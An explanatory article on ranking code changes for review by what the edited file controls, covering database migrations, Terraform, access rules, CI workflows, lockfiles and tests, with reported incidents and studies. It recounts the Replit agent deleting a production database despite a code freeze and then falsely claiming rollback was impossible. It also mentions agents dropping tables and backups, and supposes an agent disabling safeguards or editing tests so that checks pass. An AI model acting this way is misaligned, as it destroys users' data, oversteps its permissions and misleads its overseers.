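# Grading the risk of AI code changes by what the changed file controls

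## What does it mean to grade a code change by what its file controls?

Grading a code change by what its file controls is a way to decide how carefully to review it. A large program consists of thousands of files that do very different jobs. Some hold the text of a help page, while others control who can log in, define the tables of a database, or contain the instructions for building and publishing the program. A mistake in the help page leaves a misleading sentence, but a mistake in the login check can lock out every customer or let in a stranger. The method therefore ranks changes by what their files do and reserves close human review for the riskiest ones.

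Grading a code change by what its file controls matters more now that AI agents write code in bulk, because somebody has to choose which changes a person reads. An agent here is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to finish a software task with little supervision. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for over 80% of the rise.

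### From an edit to the running service

A change is a set of edits that an author proposes together. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The author works on a separate copy of the code, so the edits normally affect nobody at first.

At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, the author of a change writes a description and a test plan and asks one or more colleagues for a review. They comment on particular lines, and the author revises until a reviewer accepts the change or the author gives up on it. During this process, continuous integration (CI), an automated pipeline that builds, tests and often deploys each change, also reports whether the change passed its checks. An accepted change "lands", or joins the shared code. It then goes out to a small part of the service, known as a canary, and after that to the rest in stages. Engineers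 watch logs and other measurements, and if something breaks they roll back to the previous version. A failure in the running service that users or the business notice is an incident, which Meta calls a SEV or production incident.

Changes written by AI agents go through the same process. Meta's tool RACER works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts with the instructions and limits for one kind of chore, such as deleting unused code or moving to a newer framework. The agent makes its edit in a sandbox (an isolated environment), runs verification steps and submits the change. It tries again if the build or a test fails, and it revises the change in response to reviewers' comments. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions. A person who writes a change has thought it through before review, but the reviewer of an agent's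 change may be the first human to read it.

The safeguards along this route do not protect every file equally. Tests help if at least one of them exercises the file. A canary helps if the edit is released in stages, and a rollback helps if restoring the old file also restores the system's earlier state. Many important files fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Likelihood and consequence

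Risk has two factors, and the usual way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = likelihood that the edit causes harm × size of the harm if it does

The second factor is the edit's consequence. Older definitions sometimes split the first factor, likelihood, in two. The *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011), a reference work for people who run IT services, measures risk by the probability of a threat, the asset's vulnerability to it, and the impact. Here, likelihood covers both probability and vulnerability.

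What a file controls mainly affects how much harm a mistake could do. The likelihood of a mistake depends more on the edit, through factors such as how long and tangled it is, how well the author knows the code, and how carefully anyone tested it. But the file also helps predict mistakes, because some files are so convoluted that almost any edit to them is dangerous. And an edit to a dangerous file can be harmless, such as a spelling correction to a comment in a database script.

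Most research on risky changes has focused on likelihood. Meta, for example, describes its Diff Risk Score as a model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause an incident. Teams use such a score to set a gate, which holds changes above a chosen score for extra review or a later release. The natural measure of success is the capture rate, the share of incident-causing changes that the gate would have held. Adams and colleagues give the example of a gate that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

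A plain capture rate counts every incident-causing change once, so ten minutes of slow search and a permanent loss of customer records weigh the same. Severity still affects risk scores indirectly, because a model that learns from past incidents is trained only on faults serious enough for someone to record, which rarely include a typo on a help page. Its score therefore predicts how likely a change is to cause harm serious enough to be recorded, but gives little information about how severe that harm will be.

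Teams have four main ways to arrive at a grade:

- A path rule grades a change by the names and folders of the files it touches.
- A file-history model is a statistical model that scores files by their record, such as past incidents, size and role.
- A change-level model scores the whole change, using its size, its spread across the code, its author and its files.
- Semantic scoring grades a change by what the edited lines do, which a program-analysis tool or a language model works out.

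### A worked example

This example compares two kinds of edit: a rewrite of a help page and a migration, which is a script that changes the structure or contents of a live database. The numbers below are invented, and harm is measured in hours of staff time.

| | Help page | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the edit is wrong | 10% | 0.5% |
| Harm if it is wrong | 1 hour | 400 hours |
| Expected harm per edit | 0.1 hours | 2 hours |

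The migration goes wrong a twentieth as often as the help-page change but has twenty times the expected harm. Suppose the team has 100 changes of each kind but can review only 100 in all. If it ranks them by likelihood of error, it reviews the help pages and prevents about ten mistakes, saving 10 hours. If it ranks them by expected harm, it reviews the migrations and prevents half a mistake on average, saving 200 hours. Reviewing the help pages would save more time only if migrations went wrong less than once in 4,000 times. Even if reviewers caught only one faulty migration in ten, they would still save 20 hours on average.

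The migration ranks first here because consequence differs 400-fold between the two files and likelihood only 20-fold. If a bad migration caused only 10 hours of harm, its expected harm would be 0.05 hours and the help page would rank first. The case for grading by the file's role therefore depends on consequence varying more from file to file than likelihood varies from edit to edit. That seems plausible for most large services, but it is hard to settle empirically because the worst outcomes are rare and few teams quantify them. In practice, people rely instead on properties they can see in advance.

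### Five properties that make an edit consequential

**Reach** is how many systems, users or records an edit can affect. Code that draws one screen has little reach. A lockfile, the generated file that records the exact version of every outside package a program uses, has a lot, because every later build installs what it lists. IT managers had a method for estimating reach long before agents, which the *ITILV3 Glossary* calls component failure impact analysis. They draw a grid of services against components, mark which depends on which, and look for components whose failure would bring down several services.

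The grade also depends on the privileges the file runs with. A browser only displays the text of a help page. A deployment script runs with the keys that let it publish the product, and a bad line in it can do whatever those keys allow. Infrastructure as code, meaning files that tools use to create, change or delete servers, networks and permissions, often runs with close to an administrator's rights. A file can have wide reach without any privileges, like a company logo that appears everywhere.

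A change is reversible if putting the old file back undoes the damage. This is true of most program code, but not of a migration that has deleted a column of data, because the old script contains no copy of the data. An access fault can also be irreversible, since fixing it does not retrieve what an intruder has already copied. Xurrent, a vendor of service-management software, advises sending a change to full review if it affects a top-tier service or if the team cannot roll it back within the recovery time it has promised, however routine the change feels. Xurrent gives no data for this rule of thumb about reach and reversibility, but it matches the arithmetic above.

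How quickly a change takes effect matters because engineers can stop a staged release partway through. They may have hours between the canary and the last server. A change to a setting that every server re-reads each minute leaves them almost no time, so users notice a problem before monitoring detects it.

The last property is whether tests would reveal a fault. A miscalculated total will probably fail a test, but an access rule that is too generous may pass all of them, since every legitimate user still gets in. Strictly speaking, this property concerns likelihood, because it affects the chance that a mistake reaches the running service. It still belongs with the others because it depends heavily on the kind of file, and because a fault that nobody notices does harm for longer.

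A simple scale gives each property 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One page or internal tool | One service | Many services, or most users or records |
| Privileges | Nothing executes the file | Ordinary rights of the application | Power over data structures, servers, permissions or releases |
| Reversibility | Restoring the old file undoes the harm | Some repair work remains | Lasting loss, or recovery from backups |
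| Timing | Staged over hours or days | Everyone at the next release | Live everywhere within minutes |
| Tests | Would reveal most faults | Would reveal some | Would reveal few |

A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is medium and 7 to 10 is high. A migration might total 9, with 2 on everything except tests, where it gets 1 because a trial database catches some faults. A login check that goes out in stages gets 2 for reach, 1 for privileges, 2 for reversibility, 0 for timing and 2 for tests, which makes 7. The help page gets 3, with one point because it goes live for everyone at the next release and two because no test can detect that its advice is wrong.

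The scores can only sort changes into rough levels of risk. The migration's score of 9 is three times the help page's 3, but the harm in the worked example differed 400-fold. Because the points are added together, several low scores can also hide one extreme score. For example, a script that erases a single customer's only records has almost no reach, so it could be rated medium or even low risk. A careful team would therefore add an override that sends any irreversible change to a person. The scale also grades each change by the worst edit someone could plausibly make to the file, so it overrates most actual edits.

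### Older schemes

Grading by consequence is much older than coding agents. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, has long sorted changes by how much approval they need. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) defines a standard change as low-risk, well understood, fully documented and authorized in advance. The 2011 glossary gives a password reset as an example. An emergency change is one that staff must introduce as soon as possible. Everything else is a normal change, and Metro State's *Change Enablement* says the level of assessment for these is proportional to the risk. In 2010, Continuous Delivery, a site about frequent, automated software releases, pointed to ITIL's pre-approved changes as a lightweight route to release and urged teams to make each change less risky so that more would qualify.

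ITIL's categories mix the two factors, which can mislead. "Low-risk" could refer to either, "well understood" is mostly about likelihood, and "emergency" describes urgency. Xurrent also suggests treating any type of change that has passed review unmodified three times in a row as a candidate for pre-approval. The illustrative migration goes wrong once in 200 times, so a team would see three successes in a row 98.5% of the time. Three successes therefore provide almost no evidence about a rare but serious fault.

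The medical-device standard IEC 62304 comes much closer to grading by consequence alone. It sorts software into three safety classes, and Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* reproduces their definitions from the 2015 text. Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if any risk is acceptable after the manufacturer accounts for protections outside the software. If the risk is still unacceptable, the software is class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and class C when it is death or serious injury, as with software that controls a patient's ventilation.

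To determine the class, manufacturers set the probability that the software will fail at 1 and consider what could happen next. The Johner Institute points out that this assumption applies only to classification. Manufacturers still consider the chance that a failure will injure someone, so a mechanical stop or a person at an emergency button can lower the class. The US Food and Drug Administration set its comparable "levels of concern" before considering any protective measures. Anyone grading code files must also choose whether to count such measures. The scale above counts tests and rollback, which makes a grade more accurate while they work but out of date once somebody deletes a test.

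The class then determines how much work the manufacturer must do. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines compliance as carrying out the required processes and tasks "in accordance with the software safety class". For instance, class A software needs no documented architecture, while class C software must meet every chapter of the standard. The Johner Institute notes that unclassified software counts as class C. A team grading its own files could likewise put any folder nobody has looked at yet in its highest-risk class.

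The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would merge classes B and C, leaving two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). In July 2026, the Johner Institute did not expect a final draft before 2028.

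## What can an edit to a schema, infrastructure code or access control do?

Schemas, infrastructure code and access rules are the usual examples of high-consequence files, but bad edits to them cause different failures. A schema edit can break code that nobody changed. An infrastructure edit can delete the server a database runs on. An access edit can show one customer's records to another while every screen appears to work. Some edits of each kind are close to harmless.

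### Schemas and migrations

A schema defines the tables of a database: which columns each table has, what type of value each column holds and how the tables refer to one another. Teams usually write a change to a live schema as a migration, which a deployment script runs against the database shortly before or after the new code goes out. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, most migrations rely on the ALTER TABLE command. The documentation page *ALTER TABLE* states that an account must own a table to use the command on it. So a migration that only adds one column still runs with the power to restructure the whole table.

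Four common edits, each a line or two long, have very different effects:

| Edit | Work for the database | Code already running | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an optional column | Brief lock | Unaffected, since nothing uses the column yet | Drop the column, losing whatever it has stored since |
| Rename a column | Brief lock | Fails if it uses the old name | Rename it back, with the data intact |
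| Change a column's type | Usually rewrites the whole table under a lock | Waits, and may then fail | Convert back, unless the conversion discarded detail |
| Drop a column | Brief lock | Fails if it still refers to the column | Only a backup restores the contents |

Adding an optional column is fast even on a huge table. If the column has a fixed default value, PostgreSQL stores that value once and supplies it whenever someone reads an old row. A default that differs from row to row, such as a random number, forces the database to rewrite the table. Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL company, showed this by checking which file on disk held a table. Adding a plain column left the table in the same file, while adding one with a random default moved it to a new file.

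Even the fast version needs a lock, which is a temporary claim on the table. Most forms of ALTER TABLE take the strictest kind, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, only this lock blocks ordinary reads, and a transaction normally holds it until the transaction ends. The migration must first wait for every transaction already using the table, by default with no time limit. New queries queue behind it, so one report that has been running for an hour can turn a harmless edit into an outage. In *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, the code-hosting company GitLab describes its defence, which is to request the lock with a short time limit and try again later if the request fails. GitLab also warns that dropping a table can lock any other table it refers to, so deleting a disused archive can block the users table if the archive refers to it.

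Changing a column's type holds the lock for much longer, because PostgreSQL normally has to rewrite the table and rebuild its indexes. boringSQL, a site about PostgreSQL, tested this on a table of 7 million rows and roughly 600 megabytes. Changing one column from ordinary integers to larger ones took 21.6 seconds. At that pace, a table 100 times the size would be unreadable for 36 minutes. PostgreSQL can make some type changes without rebuilding anything, such as switching a column between its two main text types, `text` and `varchar`. Two edits that look alike to a reviewer can therefore lock a table for an instant or for half an hour.

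Renaming or dropping a column is quick for the database but can break code that is already running. During a staged release, old and new versions of a program use the same database at the same time. Many programs also use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between database tables and the program's objects. GitLab's ORM stores a list of each table's columns when the program starts, so it may keep querying a column after a migration has dropped it, even if the application's code no longer mentions it.

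GitHub (2025) reports two outages in August 2025 that followed the removal of database columns. On August 5, engineers dropped a column "no longer in direct use" from a table behind pull requests. The ORM still referred to it in some queries, and errors reached about 4% of all web and API traffic. Engineers fixed this by telling the ORM to ignore the column, but the fix missed some smaller environments and a further, minor incident followed. On August 27, they dropped a column behind the Copilot coding assistant, and on average 36% of Copilot requests failed until they repaired the schema. GitHub then blocked all column drops while it built better safeguards. Both migrations had gone to validation environments before production, so a staged rollout was not enough to prevent the outages. GitHub blamed the first outage partly on a monitoring gap, without which the rollout would have been halted.

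GitLab's procedure for dropping a column takes three releases. The first makes the code ignore the column, the second drops it, and the third removes the ignore instruction. For a rename, a migration creates a second column and keeps the two in sync until no running code needs the old name. GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* shows that the company expanded this guidance after an incident of its own. The procedure complicates grading because a drop that is safe in one release would have caused an outage one release earlier, even if the migration file were identical.

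Rolling back the code does not restore deleted data, and a migration's own undo step may not either. In GitLab's example migration for dropping a column, the undo step only adds a column with the same name and type, which is empty in every existing row. The team needs a backup to recover the values, and restoring a whole database from last night's backup discards everything customers have entered since, unless someone merges the backup and the current data by hand.

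A migration can also corrupt data without deleting any. GitLab gives the example of a column whose default value changes from 100 to 101. A program that started before the change still treats 100 as the default, so it leaves the column out when storing 100, and the database fills in 101. No error appears, and the rows stay wrong after the team reverts the migration.

Ordinary tests miss most of these faults because CI typically builds a small, fresh database, runs every migration and then tests the new code against the new schema. A lock on an empty table is too brief to cause a problem, and the tests never reproduce the condition that broke GitHub's service, a running program that relied on an outdated schema. A useful test would migrate a realistically sized copy of the database and run the previous version of the program against it.

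### Infrastructure as code

Infrastructure code describes the servers, networks, databases and permissions that should exist, and a tool works out the steps to get there, which a migration would list itself. The best-known such tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. It compares the configuration, which people and agents edit, with the recorded state, a file listing what Terraform has already created. It also checks the current settings of the real objects. It then produces a plan, which an engineer or an automated pipeline applies using credentials for the cloud account.

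According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, applying a Terraform configuration creates any object that is in the configuration but not in the recorded state, and destroys any object that is in the recorded state but no longer in the configuration. If a setting has changed, Terraform updates the object in place where the cloud provider allows that, and otherwise destroys it and creates a new one.

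Deleting ten lines of Terraform configuration can remove a running database, while deleting ten lines from a program usually removes a feature. An edit can also undo a repair that isn't recorded in any file. If an engineer changed a server's settings by hand during an outage, Terraform will by default change them back on its next run.

*Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, shows how small a destructive edit can be. In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user with a running PostgreSQL database on Amazon's cloud wanted to encrypt its storage and added one line:

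```
storage_encrypted = true
```

The plan called for Terraform to destroy the database. Another user traced this to the code that connects Terraform to Amazon. That code marks the encryption setting as one that forces a replacement. By default, Terraform destroys the old object before creating the new one. An option reverses the order, which shortens the outage, but a new database server still starts without the old records unless someone loads them.

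The same configuration contained `skip_final_snapshot = true`. HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances* explains that this setting disables the final backup when Terraform destroys a database. If the plan had gone ahead, there would have been no final backup to restore.

This database survived because the user had also set `prevent_destroy = true`, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the object. But the setting is part of the object's own configuration, so deleting the whole block removes the protection too, and Terraform then destroys the database. The error message also lists disabling the setting as one way to continue. An agent told to make the plan succeed could easily do that, producing a two-line change that looks like a security improvement and some cleanup.

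Other users reported losing data. In *Terraform destroys everytime when I apply some changes to Aurora instance*, gajalakshmi2901 reported losing an entire database after small edits such as a change of server size. The cause is unclear. The first reply said there were many possible reasons and asked for the full plan to narrow them down. A user of the rival tool Pulumi, rapid-eve-24229, lost data when the tool replaced a database. Pulumi's representative apologized and asked whether the tool had shown any warning beforehand.

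The warning matters because reviewers cannot tell the outcome from the text of the edit alone. It depends on the recorded state and on which settings the cloud provider can change in place. Tests may also miss it, because if a pipeline tries the configuration in an empty test account, the database does not exist yet and Terraform creates an encrypted one. A plan run against production is much better evidence. It ends with a count, such as "14 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy" in HashiCorp's tutorial, and Terraform then waits for someone to type "yes". Teams can also have a program read the plan before anyone approves it.

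### How agents' infrastructure changes compare with people's

Agents already write a sizeable share of this code. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests, most involving Terraform, opened between January 2025 and May 2026 in 49,241 public GitHub repositories. They looked for traces of agents in account names, descriptions and every individual commit (a saved step within a change). This let them separate disclosed agents, which openly submit pull requests, from "silent agents", whose work usually arrives under a developer's name. They also separated out conventional bots that update dependencies.

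Agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, which was about 23% of that month's total. Their changes were also larger:

| Author | Share of pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from humans in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 57.1% | 71 | 78.9% | n/a |
| Silent agent | 8.0% | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
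| Disclosed agent | 3.1% | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Conventional bot | 31.8% | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall (the share of changes accepted into the codebase), but a lower rate than humans when the comparison is made within the same repository and adjusted for size, tool and date. This is because developers tend to use silent agents in repositories that accept most changes anyway. Humans had 86.2% of their own changes merged in those repositories, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

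Merge rates are a poor guide to quality. The researchers read 60 agent changes that had been refused and found that only six had first drawn objections to the approach or failed checks. They could find no reason for 27 of the refusals.

Silent agents did not differ reliably from people in the type of work they did. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure more often than people did (34.0% of their changes against 21.4%) and extended existing infrastructure less often (7.5% against 20.2%). Creating something new is usually safer for existing data than altering what is already there, although a new server can still expose a network or run up a bill.

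Barrak and colleagues compared flaws by matching each agent's Terraform change with a human's from the same repository, opened at most 90 days apart and of similar size where possible. Their main analysis covers the 2,645 pairs in which both changes concerned Amazon's cloud. A program checked the configuration before and after each change for six known flaws, such as oversized servers or too many resources in one file. Agents introduced at least one flaw in 10.4% of changes and humans in 10.3%. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with agents doing somewhat better or worse than humans. Flaws depended far more on the task than on who made the change. Among changes that created infrastructure, about 39% of agents' and 40% of humans' introduced at least one flaw.

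These flaws are maintainability problems that the paper calls "sustainability smells", meaning signs of possible waste, and a quarter of the confirmed cases came with a stated justification. The most common flaw was a failure to keep Terraform's recorded state in a shared store. That could eventually contribute to an incident because, according to a reply in *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, Terraform can only create things without that record. None of the six checks covers deleted databases or excessive permissions, so the near-identical rates are weak evidence about whether agents cause as much serious harm as people do.

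In the study, a language model labelled 7.5% of agents' modifications to existing settings as changes that might destroy an object that holds data. This label is tentative, because the sample used to validate it contained only three destructive changes. Barrak and colleagues nonetheless put modifications in the group they consider most suitable for delegation to agents, using thresholds that they chose after seeing the results and describe as exploratory. The one-line encryption edit would count as a modification. A team could sensibly delegate most modifications and still require a person to review any plan that would destroy a database.

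### Access control

Access control consists of authentication, which establishes who someone is, for instance by checking a password, and authorization, which decides what that person may do once signed in. The application runs its authorization checks on almost every request, with only its ordinary rights. But those rights usually let it read every customer's records in the database, so a single function may be all that stops one customer from reading another's.

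Suppose that only administrators may open any customer's account, and a developer asks an agent to let support staff do so too. The original check, in the programming language Python, is a single line:

```
return user.role == "admin"
```

The agent changes it to this:

```
return user.role == "admin" or "support"
```

The new line reads like correct English but is wrong. Python checks whether the role is "admin" or the text "support" counts as true. Any non-empty text counts as true in Python, so the check now succeeds for everyone who has signed in. The correct version is `user.role in ("admin", "support")`.

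| Test | Right result | Result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A signed-out visitor asks for an account | Refused | Refused, by the separate login check |
| An administrator opens a customer's account | Admitted | Admitted |
| A support worker opens a customer's account | Admitted | Admitted |
| A customer opens another customer's account | Refused | Admitted |

A developer would naturally write the first three tests, and they all pass. Only the fourth fails, and someone has to think of writing it. The number of such tests grows quickly. A service with 5 roles and 40 protected actions has 200 combinations, most of which should be refused. Users won't report the fault either, because nobody who should have access has lost it. The opposite mistake, a rule that is too strict, produces complaints within minutes, and restoring the old file usually fixes it.

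Authorization rules can also sit in the database. With PostgreSQL's row-level security, policies attached to a table determine which rows each database user can see. A one-line migration can disable this feature for a table. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the policies then still exist but have no effect, so a reviewer who read only the policies would not see that they were disabled. Turning the feature on without writing any policies denies access to everyone it applies to.

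By default, row-level security does not apply to the table's owner. Migrations have to run as the owner, and if the tests or the application connect through the same account, the policies are never applied. Tests that connect as the owner will return the same results whether the policies are correct, wrong or disabled. The edit that disables the policies is in a migration, so a team that looks for access rules only in a folder called "auth" will miss it.

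Cloud permissions are a third location, and teams often define them in infrastructure code. An edit there can give a program the right to read or delete every file in a company's storage. In the study by Barrak and colleagues, 14.2% of silent agents' changes broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of humans', but the margin of error is too wide to establish a real difference. The share was 24.1% among agents' changes that extended existing infrastructure. Tasks often require broader permissions, so these figures count changes worth reviewing, not mistakes. Within the same repository, maintainers accepted silent agents' permission-broadening changes 1.6 percentage points less often than people's, a gap that could be due to chance.

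### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent destroying production data involved no graded file. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and an instruction file told the agent to make "No more changes without explicit permission". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported, from Lemkin's account, that the agent deleted the production database anyway. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent later wrote that it had seen an empty database and run a command without permission, assuming this was safe.

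The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. The loss was temporary only because a usable copy existed and Lemkin did not accept the agent's claim.

Grading files would not have caught this, because a gate can hold only a proposed change and the agent sent a command straight to the live database. Neither a rule that put every migration in the highest-risk class nor a careful reviewer would have made a difference.

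Replit's fixes concerned the agent's access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Siddiqi (2026), in *The system around the code*, argues that the agent was only the immediate cause and that the real cause was two environments sharing one credential. That seems mostly right, although an agent that ignores an explicit freeze is a separate problem. Prisma, which makes database tools, lists two similar cases. One agent responded to a schema warning by dropping 87 tables, and another deleted a cloud database and its backup snapshots.

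Grading therefore works only if the agent's credentials are limited. Similarly, the forum reply on resizing a database recommends, as its first choice for preventing accidental destruction, running Terraform with credentials that cannot delete the database. An agent with no production credentials can alter production only by proposing a change, which a gate can hold. However, the pipeline that carries out approved changes still needs powerful credentials, and an agent can also edit the files that contain the pipeline's instructions.

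## What can an edit to CI configuration, a lockfile or a test do?

Edits to CI configuration, lockfiles and tests seldom harm users directly. CI configuration determines which checks run, a lockfile determines which outside code goes into the build, and a test defines what counts as correct. A bad edit to any of them can weaken the checks on every later change, so the damage may show up months later in a different file.

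Suppose a team merges 500 changes a month, and one in 250 contains a fault that only one particular test would catch. Each fault that reaches users takes 20 hours of staff time. An edit that disables the test breaks nothing on the day it is merged, but if nobody notices for three months, six faults reach users and take 120 hours. Whatever the real numbers, the harm grows with the number of changes merged while the test is disabled, so the same edit does more harm in a team whose agents have tripled its output.

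### CI configuration

On GitHub, CI configuration is mostly workflow files in the `.github/workflows` folder. A service called GitHub Actions runs these files. Each file lists the events that start it, such as a new pull request, and the steps to carry out on a temporary machine. Some steps are "actions", which are ready-made components that other people publish.

Workflows that publish packages or deploy services need credentials, such as a token for a package registry or keys to a cloud account. GitHub stores these as secrets and supplies them to the workflows that reference them. It also gives each run a temporary token for the repository, which may be read-only or allow writing.

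Edits of a line or two can have large effects:

| Edit to a workflow | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Let the pipeline continue after a failed test | Later faults land with a passing result |
| Change the repository token from read to write | Any flaw in the workflow can now alter the repository |
| Start the workflow on a different event | Text or code from strangers may reach a run that holds secrets |
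| Use a different version of an outside action | New outside code runs with the workflow's credentials |

GitHub (2026) writes in its security roadmap that the combination of events, permissions and users leads to "configurations that are easy to get wrong". The ordinary pull-request event withholds secrets and write permission when a change comes from an outside contributor. A change from a branch inside the repository usually gets both, and GitHub checks it with the edited version of the workflow. An agent that can create branches in the repository counts as an insider. Unless the platform holds the run for approval, the agent's workflow edit can take effect before anyone has reviewed it, even if a gate delays merging.

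### How a title check exposed Nx's publishing token

Nx is a set of build tools with about 6 million installs a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of a theft in August 2025. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the security advisory and its timeline.

On August 21, the Nx team merged a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. It inserted each title into a command, so a command written in a title would run too. The event that triggered the workflow also gave it a token with write access to the repository, even when the pull request came from a stranger. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the workflow the next afternoon.

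The removal did not fix the vulnerability, because for this event GitHub uses the copy of the workflow on the branch the pull request targets, and some older branches still had it. The team believes the attacker targeted one of these branches on August 24.

The title check had no secrets of its own, so the team had not seen how the flaw could expose any. But the check's token could start the workflow that published Nx's packages. The attacker ran that workflow with an altered script and obtained the publishing token. On August 26, they used it to publish infected versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Installing one ran a script that searched the computer for credentials and posted them in a public repository under the victim's account. npm removed the infected versions of the main package after about four hours.

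The edit that started this would score 10 out of 10 on the five-property scale. It could affect many users, ran with power over the repository, exposed credentials that a rollback could not make secret again, took effect as soon as it merged, and contained a flaw that ordinary tests would miss. A reviewer who saw it as a script for checking titles would have scored it far lower.

A high grade might not have stopped this pull request either. Strumpflohner writes that all Nx pull requests need approval from at least one owner, so an owner presumably approved this one. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated the workflow.

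Nx's most useful fixes limited the damage a mistake could do. The pipeline no longer holds a publishing token, and a person must confirm each release with a second authentication factor. GitHub Security Lab found that the flawed workflow was still on two branches after the original fix, but judged the impact limited because publishing now required that confirmation.

Attackers have also added whole workflows of their own. A campaign called Megalodon put malicious ones into more than 5,500 open-source repositories on May 18, 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It targeted repositories with weak branch protection, the rules that stop people from committing directly to important branches. *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges organisations to audit workflow edits, particularly those from automated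 accounts.

The attacks continued in the autumn. *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that more than 500 accounts had committed such files since October 7. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, November 2026) describes a workflow that spread through stolen tokens and ran in more than 1,800 repositories. As with the Replit deletion, a gate can stop such edits only if every account, including automated ones, must submit them as proposed changes.

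### Lockfiles

Developers list the outside packages their program needs in a file called a manifest, often accepting a range of versions. The lockfile fixes one version of each package and of everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. It usually also holds a checksum for each package, which is used to detect whether somebody has altered the download.

The important part of a lockfile edit can be very small:

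```
- "version": "3.1.4"
+ "version": "3.1.5"
```

The next installation downloads all the code in version 3.1.5, none of which appears in the change. Some packages also run a script during installation, as the infected Nx did, so their code can act on a developer's computer or a CI machine before the program starts. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes a self-replicating program that compromised over 500 npm packages and searched for GitHub and cloud credentials. The checksum does not protect against a package that was malicious when its publisher released it.

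An unchanged lockfile is a useful defence. A project locked to an earlier version of Nx would have kept installing that version throughout the attack. Some users still became infected because an Nx extension for their code editor fetched the newest version whenever they opened the editor.

The risk is greatest just after a new version appears. CISA's 2026 alert advises waiting at least three hours before using a new package. The first infected Nx version was available from 6:32 p.m. to 10:44 p.m., so a team that waited three hours could still have installed it in the last 72 minutes. A one-day wait would have avoided the attack, though urgent security fixes would need an exception.

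Reviewers tend to skip lockfiles because they are long and machine-generated. One new package may need dozens of others, so a one-line edit to the manifest can produce thousands of lines in the lockfile. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) matched changes by number of files instead of lines because lockfiles often inflate the line count.

Reading every line of a lockfile would achieve little, since the entry for a malicious version looks like any other. A better check is to regenerate the lockfile from the manifest and investigate any difference. A program can also list which packages are new to the project, how recently each version was published and which ones run scripts when installed, so that a reviewer can judge ten lines instead of 2,000.

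Coding agents add another risk, because language models sometimes name packages that do not exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else, but an attacker can guess a plausible name, register it and wait for an agent to install it. The tool that writes a lockfile looks up each name in the registry, so an invented name normally gets into the lockfile only if somebody has registered it, and that person may be an attacker. A team could reasonably require a person to approve any package that the project has never used, even if it lets routine updates through.

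Workflows also depend on outside code. A workflow typically refers to an action by a tag such as `v4`, which the action's publisher can move to different code. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) concerns tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change touches, which a team needs to know to grade changes by path. Once compromised, the action could disclose the secrets of workflows that used it. An attack through a moved tag doesn't edit the victim's repository, so the team has no change to grade.

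GitHub (2026) made lockfiles for workflows generally available on October 28, 2026. A workflow that uses one runs the recorded version of each action, even if the action's tag later points to a different version. Updating an action then requires an edit to the lockfile, and a gate can hold that edit. When it announced the preview, GitHub (2026) warned that locking does not determine whether an action is safe.

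van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, shows one workflow before and after locking. The old version identified each action by a 40-character fingerprint. The new one has a readable tag such as `v7.0.1`, and a generated file called `actions.lock` now fixes the exact version. The workflow is easier to read, but the text that decides what runs has moved into a file reviewers are likely to skip.

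### Tests, ownership files and agent settings

A test records what the program should do, so editing one changes the standard for judging the code. In the support-staff example, only one test revealed that customers could open one another's accounts. A one-word edit to that test, changing the expected result from "refused" to "admitted", would let the faulty rule pass.

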